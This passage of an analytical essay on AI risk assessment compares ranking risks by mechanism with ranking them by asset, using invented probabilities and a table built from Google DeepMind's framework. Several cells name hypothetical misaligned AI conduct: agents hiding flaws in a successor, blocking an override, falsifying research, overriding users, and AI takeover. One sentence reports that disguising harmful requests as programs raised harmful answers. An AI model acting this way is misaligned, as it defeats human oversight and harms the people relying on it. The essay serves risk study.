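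A seventh loss, "people outside the company die or suffer injury", might not change the hazards much. Most of the existing eight could lead to it, including an agent's code going into use without an effective check. The extra loss would matter more when the company decides how much to spend on prevention. Suppose a safeguard costs $5 million a year and lowers the yearly chance that someone steals a model by one percentage point. A theft would cost the company $200 million and everyone else $10 billion. The expected savings are then:

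- for the company, 0.01 × $200 million = $2 million a year
- for everyone else, 0.01 × $10 billion = $100 million a year.

If the company counts only its own losses, the safeguard isn't worth buying. If it counts everyone's, the safeguard is a bargain.

The developer's losses cover some of this indirectly, since a company whose model killed people would probably lose customers, lawsuits and its reputation. But that would happen only if someone traced the deaths to the model. A company also can't lose more than it is worth, and the harm to other people can be greater than that.

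Leaving deaths to a society-level analysis could work if someone carried out that second analysis, with the developer as one component and its regulators above it. Leveson's account of the Moerdijk explosion extends that far. She found that Dutch inspectors, partly because they lacked resources, had mainly checked whether companies had the right procedures on paper. Carlucci and colleagues note some connections to risks for society but don't attempt a second analysis for AI. Adding the seventh loss to the developer's list would be quicker, and SB 53 already requires large developers to assess some risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries.

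## Does starting from assets change which risks come first?

Starting from assets can change which risk comes first, because it adds together dangers that a list of mechanisms keeps separate. A shared cause or a modest disagreement about what the assets are worth can easily reverse the new order. Starting from assets more reliably changes which safeguards look attractive.

### How the order reverses

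Suppose four mechanisms could each cause a ten-day winter blackout, and a fifth could poison a region's drinking water. Either disaster would cost $10 billion, so the power supply and the water supply count equally. These costs and all the probabilities below are invented.

| Mechanism | Asset | Chance per year |
|---|---|---|
| An AI agent at the treatment works adds the wrong chemicals | Water supply | 4% |
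| A malicious user attacks the grid with a model's help | Power supply | 2% |
| An agent running the grid misjudges the load | Power supply | 1.5% |
| A faulty update disables the control rooms | Power supply | 1.5% |
| An agent disables the manual override | Power supply | 1% |

A list of mechanisms puts the water first, at twice the chance of the next entry. But if the other four are independent, the chance that at least one of them causes a blackout in a given year is:

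1 − 0.98 × 0.985 × 0.99 × 0.985 ≈ 0.059, or 5.9 per cent

The power supply now comes first, with an expected loss of about $587 million a year against $400 million for the water supply. Both rankings are correct, because the mechanism list shows the most likely single route to a disaster and the asset list shows which disaster is more likely.

Either order can change if someone divides the list differently. If the analysts had recorded the water mechanism as three separate faults of about 1.35 per cent each, the attack on the grid would top the list of mechanisms. Similarly, if the power supply were two regional grids worth $5 billion each, with a 5.9 per cent chance of failure for each, the expected loss would be $293 million per grid and water would top the list of assets. Morgan, Florig and colleagues (2000) pointed out in *Categorizing Risks for Risk Ranking* that any practical ranking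 has to group hazards, and that choosing the groups requires value judgements that can affect the result. They thought most organisations should begin with initiating events or with what enters the environment, which is closer to a list of mechanisms, and then adjust the groups.

The reversal also requires more precise estimates than anyone has. In the broad bands that Wisakanto and colleagues use, every entry in the table would fall between 1 and 10 per cent, and so would the combined figure of 5.9 per cent, so an assessor could not rank them. Grouping would make a visible difference only if many small mechanisms threatened the same asset. For example, twenty independent mechanisms at 0.5 per cent each give a 9.5 per cent chance of losing it.

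### When the four routes share a cause

The figure of 5.9 per cent depends on the four mechanisms being independent. If the three that look less dangerous occurred only in years when the attack also occurred, the chance of a blackout would be 2 per cent, half the chance of losing the water. If no two of the four occurred in the same year, it would be 6 per cent. We can't tell from the four separate estimates where between 2 and 6 per cent the true figure lies.

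It doesn't take much dependence to undo the reversal. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance each year that somebody tampers with an AI model used throughout the electricity industry, and that this sets off all four mechanisms at once. Each mechanism keeps the same total chance as before, but now part of that chance comes from the tampering. The earlier calculation counted the tampering four times, so we have to take out three of them:

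1 − (0.98 × 0.985 × 0.99 × 0.985) ÷ 0.99³ ≈ 0.030, or 3.0 per cent

The water supply ranks first again. In this example, the two assets would tie if the chance of tampering were only about 0.65 per cent. That much dependence seems realistic, since utilities often buy software from the same few suppliers.

The tampered model doesn't appear in the table, although stopping the tampering would make all four routes to a blackout less likely. An analyst using either list could miss the tampering, because finding it requires asking why the mechanisms occur.

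Mechanisms can also make each other worse. *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) gives the example of the deadliest accident in aviation, in which two planes collided on a runway. After a terrorist attack at another airport, so many planes had been diverted to this one that the usual separate routes for taxiing and take-off were out of use. Similarly, a faulty update might leave a power grid's operators unable to monitor it just when an attacker was looking for a way in. Adding up the separate probabilities would miss this interaction.

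### One mechanism that damages many assets

Conversely, assessing each asset alone can make a widespread danger look small. Suppose criminals using AI to find software flaws have a 1 per cent chance each year of disabling each of five assets: a power grid, a waterworks, a hospital network, a payment system and a port. Each loss would again cost $10 billion, so each owner's expected loss is $100 million a year.

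An AI developer could prevent this misuse for $200 million a year. None of the five owners would pay for that alone, but together they would save $500 million. The saving is the same whether the five losses tend to happen together or separately, because expected losses to different assets simply add up. (Two routes to the same blackout are different, since the power can only go out once.)

The remedy is a table with a row for each mechanism and a column for each asset. The columns show which assets are in most danger, after allowing for overlap, and the rows show which mechanisms do the most damage overall. Adding up a row is easy, but the five owners are separate organisations and none of them is responsible for doing it. A developer or a national government is better placed to do it, which is a good reason for at least one of them to keep a list of mechanisms.

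### Blocking a route or limiting the damage

Suppose a government could completely block the attack on the grid. The chance of a blackout would fall from 5.9 to 3.9 per cent. Alternatively, it could buy hospital generators, heated shelters and spare transformers that halve the damage from any blackout, whatever caused it. Blackouts would be just as likely as before, but the expected loss would equal that from a 2.9 per cent chance of the full damage.

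| Safeguard | Yearly saving | Expected yearly loss that remains, power and water together |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | $987 million |
| Block the attack on the grid | $192 million | $795 million |
| Halve the damage from any blackout | $293 million | $693 million |
| Block the mechanism that poisons the water | $400 million | $587 million |

If the two power safeguards cost the same, limiting the damage is better as long as it cuts the damage by at least a third. Dependence between the mechanisms doesn't weaken this result. In the extreme case, where the chance of a blackout is only 2 per cent, blocking the attack would still leave a 1.5 per cent chance from the other routes, so it would save $50 million a year, while halving the damage would save $100 million.

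The last row shows a problem with starting from assets, because the asset most at risk isn't always the one where money would reduce risk the most. The power supply is in more danger than the water supply, but if all three safeguards cost the same, the government should protect the water first, because a single safeguard would remove the whole danger to it.

The example also explains why people who start from mechanisms tend to choose measures on the model, such as filters, access limits and monitoring. They consider one row at a time, and in each row blocking the mechanism is twice as good as halving the damage. For the attack, it removes 2 percentage points instead of 1. Halving the damage looks better only after adding up its benefits over all four rows. People who start from the power supply begin with that total, so they are more likely to notice the value of resilience, the ability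 to withstand and recover from a disaster.

Resilience also helps against mechanisms that nobody has listed. A standard insurance model that Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) adapt in *Dark Speculation* makes this clear. If N disasters happen in some period and Z is the loss from each, the total loss is:

X = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N

Halving every Z halves X, even if we don't know how often disasters happen or why. But we can't work out what share of the loss we would avoid by blocking one route unless we know how likely that route is compared with all the others.

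The loss from a given disaster can also be easier to estimate than its probability. Carpenter and colleagues describe how the US terrorism insurance programme has required insurers to estimate their losses from a car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta. The insurers had to include damaged property, interrupted business and medical costs for workers, and could do so without knowing how likely such a bomb was. But a government deciding whether to buy generators does need some idea of the probability. If the chance of a blackout were 0.59 per cent instead of 5.9 per cent, halving the damage would save only $29 million a year.

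Even a good ranking of safeguards can lead to bad purchases. Cox (2009), in *What's Wrong with Hazard‐Ranking Systems?*, recommends that organisations choose a portfolio of safeguards rather than buying down a ranked list until the money runs out, because the benefits of different safeguards are often uncertain and correlated. Two filters might top the list, but if they use the same technique, a single trick could defeat both. One filter and a stock of spare transformers might be a better combination. The benefits can also overlap. Once the generators and shelters have halved the damage, blocking the attack on the grid saves $96 million a year instead of $192 million.

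### Prevention, response and resilience

Researchers who study human extinction have faced the same choice between safeguards, with the survival of humanity as the only asset. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues describe three layers of defence. Prevention stops a catastrophe from happening, response stops it from becoming global, and resilience stops a global catastrophe from killing everyone or leaving survivors who can't recover. The probability of extinction from a given risk is then:

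p = c × g × e

Here c is the chance of a catastrophe, g is the chance that a catastrophe becomes global, and e is the chance that a global catastrophe ends in extinction. If these were 10, 20 and 5 per cent, p would be 0.1 per cent. Halving any one of them would halve p, so Cotton-Barratt and colleagues advise asking which factor we can halve most often. In this example, lowering e by 2.5 percentage points would halve p, while lowering c by the same amount would reduce p by only a quarter.

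They conclude that a large enough budget should usually be split across all three layers, because the cheapest improvements in each layer run out. The exception is a layer that can't do much. For example, a large asteroid impact would almost certainly cause a global catastrophe, so they would spend the money on deflecting asteroids and securing food supplies instead of on response.

This supports looking beyond prevention, but it doesn't settle which risks come first. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues compare layers of defence for a given risk or group of risks, and leave open how to divide money between risks. They also suggest that working on risk factors, such as bad global governance, might be better than working on specific risks.

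In *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, a chapter first published in 2018, Liu, Lauta and Maas (2024) go further in criticising the focus on causes. They describe existential risk as the product of hazard, vulnerability and exposure. They define a hazard as an external source of danger, such as an earthquake. Vulnerability is a weakness in society, such as badly built houses, and exposure is the contact between the two, such as a city on a fault line. Their examples of vulnerability include centralised national electricity grids that are all built in much the same way.

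Liu and colleagues argue that blocking one path to a terrible outcome may not make it much less likely, because other paths lead there too. In the case of AI, they thought researchers had concentrated on the most direct path, a superintelligent system whose values conflict with ours. Less advanced AI could also contribute to a catastrophe, for example by helping a country find its rival's hidden nuclear weapons, which would make deterrence less stable. They think this favours adapting society to withstand shocks, which can begin now while others work on the hazards.

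The invented blackout figures support part of this argument, since blocking the most likely of four routes removed only a third of the danger. But if one route accounts for nearly all of the danger, as it does for the water supply, few other measures would reduce the danger as much as blocking it. Liu and colleagues also accept that some hazards are so large that vulnerability and exposure hardly matter, such as a physics experiment that makes our part of the universe uninhabitable.

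### Opponents who adapt and losses that last

Resilience is less useful against an opponent who can plan around it. Generators protect a hospital from a faulty update, but an attacker might sabotage the fuel supply first. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues recognise this problem in their category of agency risk, where someone or something deliberately tries to reach everyone and could anticipate people's plans for survival. One of their examples is an AI agent that kills humans to stop them interfering with its objectives.

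Adaptive opponents complicate prevention too. If the government blocks the 2 per cent attack on the grid, the attacker may bribe an engineer instead, and the chance of a blackout won't fall all the way to 3.9 per cent. If an AI system can itself find new ways to fail, as Wisakanto and colleagues warn, a fixed yearly probability for each mechanism will soon be out of date.

Multiplying risk factors can also rank risks wrongly. In *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, Brown and Cox (2011) criticise the formula risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence because it leaves out correlations between the terms. Suppose a substation has a 50 per cent chance of attracting an attacker and a 50 per cent chance of being unguarded. The formula gives a 25 per cent chance of a successful attack. If the attacker watches the guards and comes only when they are away, the chance could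 be as high as 50 per cent. A second substation, where both chances are 60 per cent and unrelated, would rank higher at 36 per cent, although it is safer than the first would be with such an attacker. Putting numbers into Liu and colleagues' formula could lead to the same mistake. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues avoid it because they define g and e as chances given that the earlier defences have failed.

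Critics of Brown and Cox replied that intelligence analysts already consider what terrorists know. Brown and Cox answered that analysts can't do this when the terrorists know more than they do. An attacker who learns of the analysts' estimates can choose the target they considered least likely to be attacked. Brown and Cox still recommend making infrastructure more resilient, along with better methods for deciding what to defend. That advice seems right for ordinary attackers. A criminal gang can demand less money for ending a blackout that does less damage, so resilience may discourage some attacks.

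The objection is much stronger when the loss is irreversible. A stock of generators cannot halve the harm of extinction, and if people permanently lose the power to govern themselves, nobody will be able to restore it. Resilience could still help beforehand. For example, keeping manual control of power stations could make a takeover harder. But if an AI system were capable enough to defeat every response and find every survivor, g and e would both be close to 1, and p would be almost equal to c. Nearly all the benefit would then come from prevention, as developers who concentrate on their models already assume. People who expect this kind of disaster have good reason to care less about resilience than people who mainly fear blackouts.

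### Has any organisation changed its priorities this way?

There is no good evidence that any AI developer or regulator has changed its priorities by starting from assets. Meta comes closest because it starts from catastrophic outcomes, but it doesn't say in its framework whether this changed the priority of any risk. Carlucci and colleagues started from losses but chose not to rank what they found.

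Governments have more experience ranking other risks. In *Comparative Risk Projects*, Konisky describes how public agencies at every level of government in the United States compared environmental problems by the risks they posed to human health and other things people value, to help set priorities. But the agencies designed their projects differently, so their rankings are hard to compare, and a ranking doesn't show that anyone changed spending because of it.

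Other official work provides even weaker evidence. In 2016, the US Department of Homeland Security asked for an assessment to help it set priorities, and RAND (2018) organised it by natural and man-made threats and hazards, not by assets. The United Nations disaster risk office has adopted some of Liu and colleagues' thinking. According to the essay *What could go wrong?*, a 2023 report from the office defined hazards that could escalate into global catastrophes partly by the vulnerabilities and exposures they combine with. This changes how people describe risks, but it may or may not affect what they spend on them.

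One could rank the same AI risks twice, once by mechanism and once by asset, and see whether the results differ enough to matter. Morgan and colleagues thought that repeating a ranking with different categories could be useful, but that government agencies were unlikely to have the resources or patience to do it. They suggested that other groups in society might. For AI, a university or research institute could start with a developer's published categories, though it would have to supply most of the probabilities itself.

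### How much are the assets worth?

The power supply came first only because the two assets had the same value. If the water supply were worth about 1.5 times as much, the two would roughly tie, and above that the water would come first. People could probably agree roughly on how power and water compare, since both losses mostly involve deaths, illness and money. It would be much harder to agree on how many blackouts are as bad as one stolen election. Someone who thinks a stolen election is ten times worse than a blackout will rank it first even if it is several times less likely.

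More data won't settle that disagreement. People also value things that make them less safe. Liu and colleagues give the example of New Orleans after Hurricane Katrina, when the US government spent billions rebuilding a city that it knew would remain in danger. Residents had reasons to return, such as history and identity, that an analysis based only on survival would leave out.

A list of mechanisms ranked by probability also depends on a value judgment, because it treats every outcome as equally bad. Starting from assets at least makes people state how much they value each one, so others can object. They could also publish the ranking under several sets of values and see which risks stay near the top. For someone who thinks extinction is thousands of times worse than any other loss, grouping risks by asset may change very little, since survival would come first under almost any plausible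 probabilities.

Disagreement about values matters less when the safeguards protect the same asset. A government can choose between blocking the attack on the grid and halving the damage from a blackout without deciding how important the power supply is compared with an election.

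## Does separating them help to find what a risk assessment has left out?

Separating harms from mechanisms helps to find omissions, because people can then pair each harm with each mechanism and look for combinations that nobody has considered. However, the evidence for this is a handful of worked examples, and the method can't reveal a danger whose harm or mechanism is missing from the lists.

Developers could use help finding the risks they have left out. When Stelling and colleagues scored 12 companies' safety frameworks, none scored above 10 per cent for having a process to find new risk domains. Some scored much higher for covering familiar domains, including OpenAI at 63 per cent and Google DeepMind at 43 per cent. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and G42 scored above 10 per cent for explaining why they had left other domains out. Cohere said it excluded self-replicating AI because studies of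 the danger were methodologically immature. That is a reason to do better studies, but it doesn't show that the danger is small.

Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind have revised their frameworks since then. Google DeepMind (2025) also says its assessments include systematic risk identification. If that means sorting a new model's abilities into the existing domains, it won't reveal a missing domain.

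### Rows, columns and cells

The table that helps to rank risks, with assets as rows and mechanisms as columns, can serve here too. Each cell needs a scenario in which that mechanism damages that asset, a test of whether the scenario could happen, and a safeguard.

One cell, for example, covers cyberattacks on a city's water supply. In the scenario, criminals use a model to find a flaw in the utility's software and shut off the water. In the test, the model tries to break into a copy of the utility's network. The safeguards might be a filter on the model and pumps that staff can work by hand.

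Such a table can reveal three kinds of gap. An asset is missing if nobody has assessed any way of damaging it, so its row is blank or absent. A mechanism is missing if nobody has assessed it for any asset, so its column is blank or absent. A cell is untested if somebody has written down the scenario but never checked whether it could happen. Untested cells are the easiest to resolve, since someone already knows what to test. To find a missing asset, a developer may have to talk to people outside the company who could be harmed.

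### Google DeepMind's framework as a table

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* is a fair example because it covers more than most. Stelling and colleagues found that only Google DeepMind, of the 12 companies, covered all four domains they had suggested. The commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* describes the April 2026 version as covering two broad types of risk. One is misuse, which includes CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The other combines automated AI research with misalignment.

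The columns below follow that scheme. The rows and scenarios are examples, and the company's own analysis may contain others. "Self-government" refers to what citizens decide together, and "human agency" to a person's ability to run their own life.

| Asset | CBRN weapons | Cyberattacks | Harmful manipulation | AI research and misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life and health | Terrorists release a virus made with a model's help | Attackers disable a hospital's equipment | A campaign talks parents out of vaccinating their children | An agent hides dangerous flaws in its successor |
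| Critical services | A radioactive bomb closes a port | Attackers black out a region | Fake messages start a bank run | An agent blocks the grid operators' override |
| Political self-government | – | Attackers alter the electoral roll | A ruling party deceives voters to stay in power | AI systems take over decisions that nobody can reverse |
| Human agency | – | – | A chatbot steers users into choices they would reject on reflection | An agent overrides what its user has decided |
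| Shared knowledge | – | Attackers corrupt a medical database | Persuasive fakes leave people unsure what to believe | An agent falsifies research results |
| Natural environment | A toxic release poisons a river | Attackers open a chemical plant's valves | – | – |

Six of the 24 cells are empty, most for good reason. Three are under CBRN weapons. A nerve agent could frighten voters or kill scientists, but only by threatening or taking lives, so these cells would need the same tests and safeguards as the cell for life and health. A stalker who takes over someone's phone reduces that person's agency, but on a far smaller scale than the severe harm the framework is meant for. Propaganda against environmental laws would work much like propaganda about anything else.

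The blank in the bottom right corner deserves more thought because an AI system that gathered resources on a huge scale could damage the environment without anybody intending it. Safeguards designed to protect people might not prevent that damage.

The more important gaps are missing columns. The agent that misjudges the load on the power grid endangers an asset in the table, but it fits none of the four columns because nobody has misused it and it has no aim of its own. The row for the natural environment has a similar problem. Neither of its two entries covers AI's best-known effect on the environment, its electricity use, which occurs when everything works as intended.

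An analyst would have to check the company's other policies before calling either of these a gap. Google may well cover its energy use in another policy, just as OpenAI covers manipulation in only one of its two frameworks.

An entry in a cell can also cover less than it seems to. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) quotes Google's definition of harmful manipulation, which covers models that people could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors in identified high stakes contexts". Thousands of small falsehoods in low-stakes contexts would fall outside that definition, though they could slowly make it harder for people to tell what is true. Shared knowledge is therefore arguably a missing asset, even though three of its four cells have entries.

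Outsiders can't easily tell which cells are untested, because Google DeepMind sets its thresholds by ability, so one hacking test has to cover every cell in that column. For manipulation, a company representative told Axios about new evaluations that include human participants. Such an experiment can show that a model changes people's minds, but not that it could swing an election or start a bank run. It would help to record in each cell whether anyone has tested the ability and whether anyone has tested the other steps between that ability and harm to the asset.

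### What other tables have found

The closest precedent is *Classifying global catastrophic risks* (Avin, Wintle and colleagues, 2018), which classifies each disaster by the critical system it damages, the way the damage spreads around the world, and the failure to prevent or limit it. A critical system is one that people need to survive in their present numbers and condition, such as the food supply. In an asteroid disaster, people fail to deflect the asteroid, dust from the impact spreads through the atmosphere, and the food supply collapses for lack of sunlight.

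Avin and colleagues arranged eight scenarios in a table by the critical systems they affect and how they spread. The table showed that asteroids, volcanic super-eruptions and nuclear wars could all starve people by blocking the sun, which strengthens the case for producing food without sunlight. A second table placed six remedies on the same grid, so a reader can look for dangers that none of them addresses. Avin and colleagues left failures of prevention out of both tables because including them would have divided the scenarios too finely. For example, a pandemic that governments missed because they had underfunded veterinary surveillance would need a separate entry from one that escaped from a laboratory.

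The only AI scenario in the table involved a weapon. Koessler and Schuett (2023), in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, used the same classification to find another. They combined the food supply with automation bias, the belief that machines are more accurate or reliable than people, and got a scenario in which food chains depend entirely on AI and then break down. The method did find a missing combination, but an imaginative person might have thought of it without a table.

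Koessler and Schuett also reproduce a table by Google DeepMind researchers that crosses two lists of mechanisms. One lists technical sources of misalignment, such as a system that exploits a flaw in its stated objective. The other lists paths to catastrophe, through either a single AI system that seeks power or several systems interacting. The researchers filled the cells with published arguments but had to put question marks in two of the six, both for interacting systems. Since neither list covers assets, the things people could lose, the benefit may come from crossing any two lists.

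Galdon Clavell and colleagues give the clearest example of an untested cell. They list three mechanisms for leaks of personal information and have tests for two. The third is cross-customer contamination, in which one customer's data reaches another customer of the same system. It stays in their records as a "visible empty slot". Their grade for GPT-4 shows why recording the gap is useful. The model got an E, the worst grade, for privacy as a whole, but nobody could tell from the grade that leaks were the only privacy risk they had assessed. Eticas publishes its mechanisms only for worked examples, though, so outsiders can't see most of its empty slots.

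*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has a much larger table, which compares 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions. Three people independently coded each of the 1,430 cells from public documents.

| Insurer's public position | Cells | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Covers the threat | 243 | 17.0% |
| Unclear | 127 | 8.9% |
| Excludes the threat | 91 | 6.4% |
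| Not applicable, or no public position | 969 | 67.8% |

The last row is a warning to anyone making such a table. A policy against deepfakes has nothing to do with a model that slowly becomes less accurate, so that cell is empty for good reason. Other cells are empty because no insurer has taken a public position. Leung and colleagues gave both the same code, so we can't tell how many of the 969 cells are gaps. A table for AI safety should distinguish "no plausible route" from "nobody has looked". (The figure for covered threats is also an upper bound, because it often relies on how insurers describe their products rather than on contracts.)

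Leung and colleagues found their most important gap by looking beyond single cells. If one AI provider's failure led thousands of businesses to claim at once, no product they studied would cover the combined loss. For a single business's claim, they rated three products "unclear", which doesn't sound alarming by itself.

### The case for sorting by how harm arises

Kim, An and colleagues (2026) argue in *KSAFE-MM* that examining mechanisms is the better way to find gaps. KSAFE-MM is a benchmark of 14,135 items that tests whether AI models respond safely to harmful requests in Korean, most of which come with images. They built part of it from an older benchmark that sorts requests into 13 scenarios, such as fraud and physical harm.

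Kim and colleagues object that these categories describe what a request is about and therefore overlap, since fraud and economic harm both involve lost money. The categories also leave out some dangers specific to AI, and they have no hierarchy that would make gaps easy to find. Kim and colleagues prefer to ask how the harm arises, and they distinguish content that is harmful in itself, content that does harm depending on how people use it, and content that breaks the law or violates someone's rights.

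When they re-sorted the older benchmark, they found too few requests about copyright and chatbots that claim to have feelings, so they added more. This is some evidence for their view. But their 11 narrower categories include violence, hate, sexual content and privacy, which look more like topics or harms than mechanisms, so they may have found the gaps just by comparing one list with another.

Kim and colleagues found other gaps by asking what matters to Koreans. Models can distort Korean history, for instance by falsely linking North Korea to the May 18 Democratic Uprising of 1980. To collect such cases, they started from 98 major social issues and Korean online communities, and had a model suggest 50 sensitive topics for each of the 11 categories. They kept 533 of the 550 topics after checking them. In effect, they combined a list of what people care about with a list of types of harm.

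Kim and colleagues' results support the case for mechanisms in a different way. One version of Google's Gemma model gave harmful answers to 13.4 per cent of the plain requests, and to 74.2 per cent when the same requests were disguised as programs for the model to run. An assessor who had tried only plain requests would have marked the cell as tested and badly underestimated the danger.

### Do the two approaches find different gaps?

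Separating them probably helps, because working from a list of assets tends to reveal missing mechanisms, and working from a list of mechanisms tends to reveal missing assets. An analyst who starts from the power supply and asks what else could cut it off will eventually think of an agent that misjudges the load, which has no column in the table above. An analyst who starts from manipulation and asks what else it could damage may think of shared knowledge, which many lists of assets leave out. Analysts should therefore start from the assets if they suspect that an assessment has missed a mechanism, and from the mechanisms if they suspect that it has missed an asset.

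Koessler and Schuett recommend that companies keep at least two complementary classifications of catastrophic risk, because any single one will probably miss something important. They also report that STPA, which starts from losses, may find different causes from other methods rather than a greater number. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* similarly combines two analyses, rating a risk on general attributes to suggest measures that would work for many risks, and tracing its pathway to suggest measures specific to that risk. The paper took three of its six risks from what developers already test. It added the other three, including environmental risk, partly because they had different combinations of attributes.

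None of this shows how much the gaps differ in practice, which would take a direct comparison.

### What a full table can still miss

People who have filled in every cell of a table may think their risk assessment is complete. Koessler and Schuett warn that classifications are rarely comprehensive in practice, and Ziosi and colleagues, citing them, warn of a "misleading sense of completeness" where data are lacking. With a little more imagination, someone could fill the six empty cells in the table above, but the table would still leave out the agent that misjudges the load.

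A table of harms and mechanisms has no column for a mechanism that nobody knows about. Avin and colleagues hoped that exploring neglected combinations would help people discover unknown dangers, but admitted that even an exhaustive search of their table would not rule out "black swans" (extreme surprises). A column headed "anything else" might help a little if somebody were required to fill it in. Resilience measures such as hand-operated pumps could also go there.

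Risk factors don't fit into cells either. If competition between developers halves the time they spend on testing, every column becomes more dangerous. Writing this in all 24 cells would make one cause look like 24, while leaving it out would hide it. It is probably best to list risk factors separately, beside the table. For competition, Koessler and Schuett suggest causal mapping, in which a group draws events and connects them with arrows. Such a map can show a feedback loop, for example when one company cuts its testing because a rival did, and the rival then cuts its own further.

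The rows also affect one another. Sienicki and Sienicki note that electricity, communications, transport, finance and health care depend on each other, so disruption can spread between them if nothing contains it. The harm in one cell can then become the mechanism in another. They add that gradual, permanent disempowerment can happen without starting from a local incident, in which case there may be no event to record.

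Finally, the work grows quickly as rows and columns are added. The table above has 24 cells, or 72 entries if each cell has a scenario, a test and a safeguard. A table with 15 assets and 20 mechanisms would have 300 cells and 900 entries. Adding a third dimension for five ways safeguards fail, like the one Avin and colleagues left out, would make 1,500 cells. The three coders of the insurance table had to make 4,290 separate judgements, although some of its threats nearly always occur together. It seems better to begin with a few broad rows and columns, and to divide a cell only if its parts would need different safeguards.

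### How to compare the methods

An experiment could show whether teams find more gaps by starting from assets or from mechanisms. Organisers could give 20 teams the same documents about one AI system and two days to find what its risk assessment had left out. Five teams would start from assets, five from mechanisms and five from an empty table, and five would simply brainstorm. Experts who didn't know which method each team had used would then judge which of the reported gaps were real. AI companies could supply unpublished incidents involving similar systems, so that the experts wouldn't have to rely only on their own opinions.

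The number of gaps that both teams find would be as informative as the number each team finds. Suppose an asset team and a mechanism team each find 30 real gaps, and 12 of these are the same. If two teams using the same method usually share more, say 22, that suggests the methods find different gaps. If two asset teams also share only 12, the difference comes from the people on the teams.

The overlap also gives a rough idea of how much both teams missed. Ecologists use the same calculation to estimate an animal population from two rounds of trapping:

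total gaps ≈ (found by the first team × found by the second team) ÷ found by both = (30 × 30) ÷ 12 = 75

Together the two teams found 30 + 30 − 12 = 48 different gaps, which leaves about 27 of the estimated 75. The calculation assumes the teams work independently and every gap is equally easy to find. The estimate will be too high if the methods lead the teams to different gaps, and too low if some dangers are hard for anyone to imagine. A developer could try this with two teams before its next release and publish the estimate beside the table.
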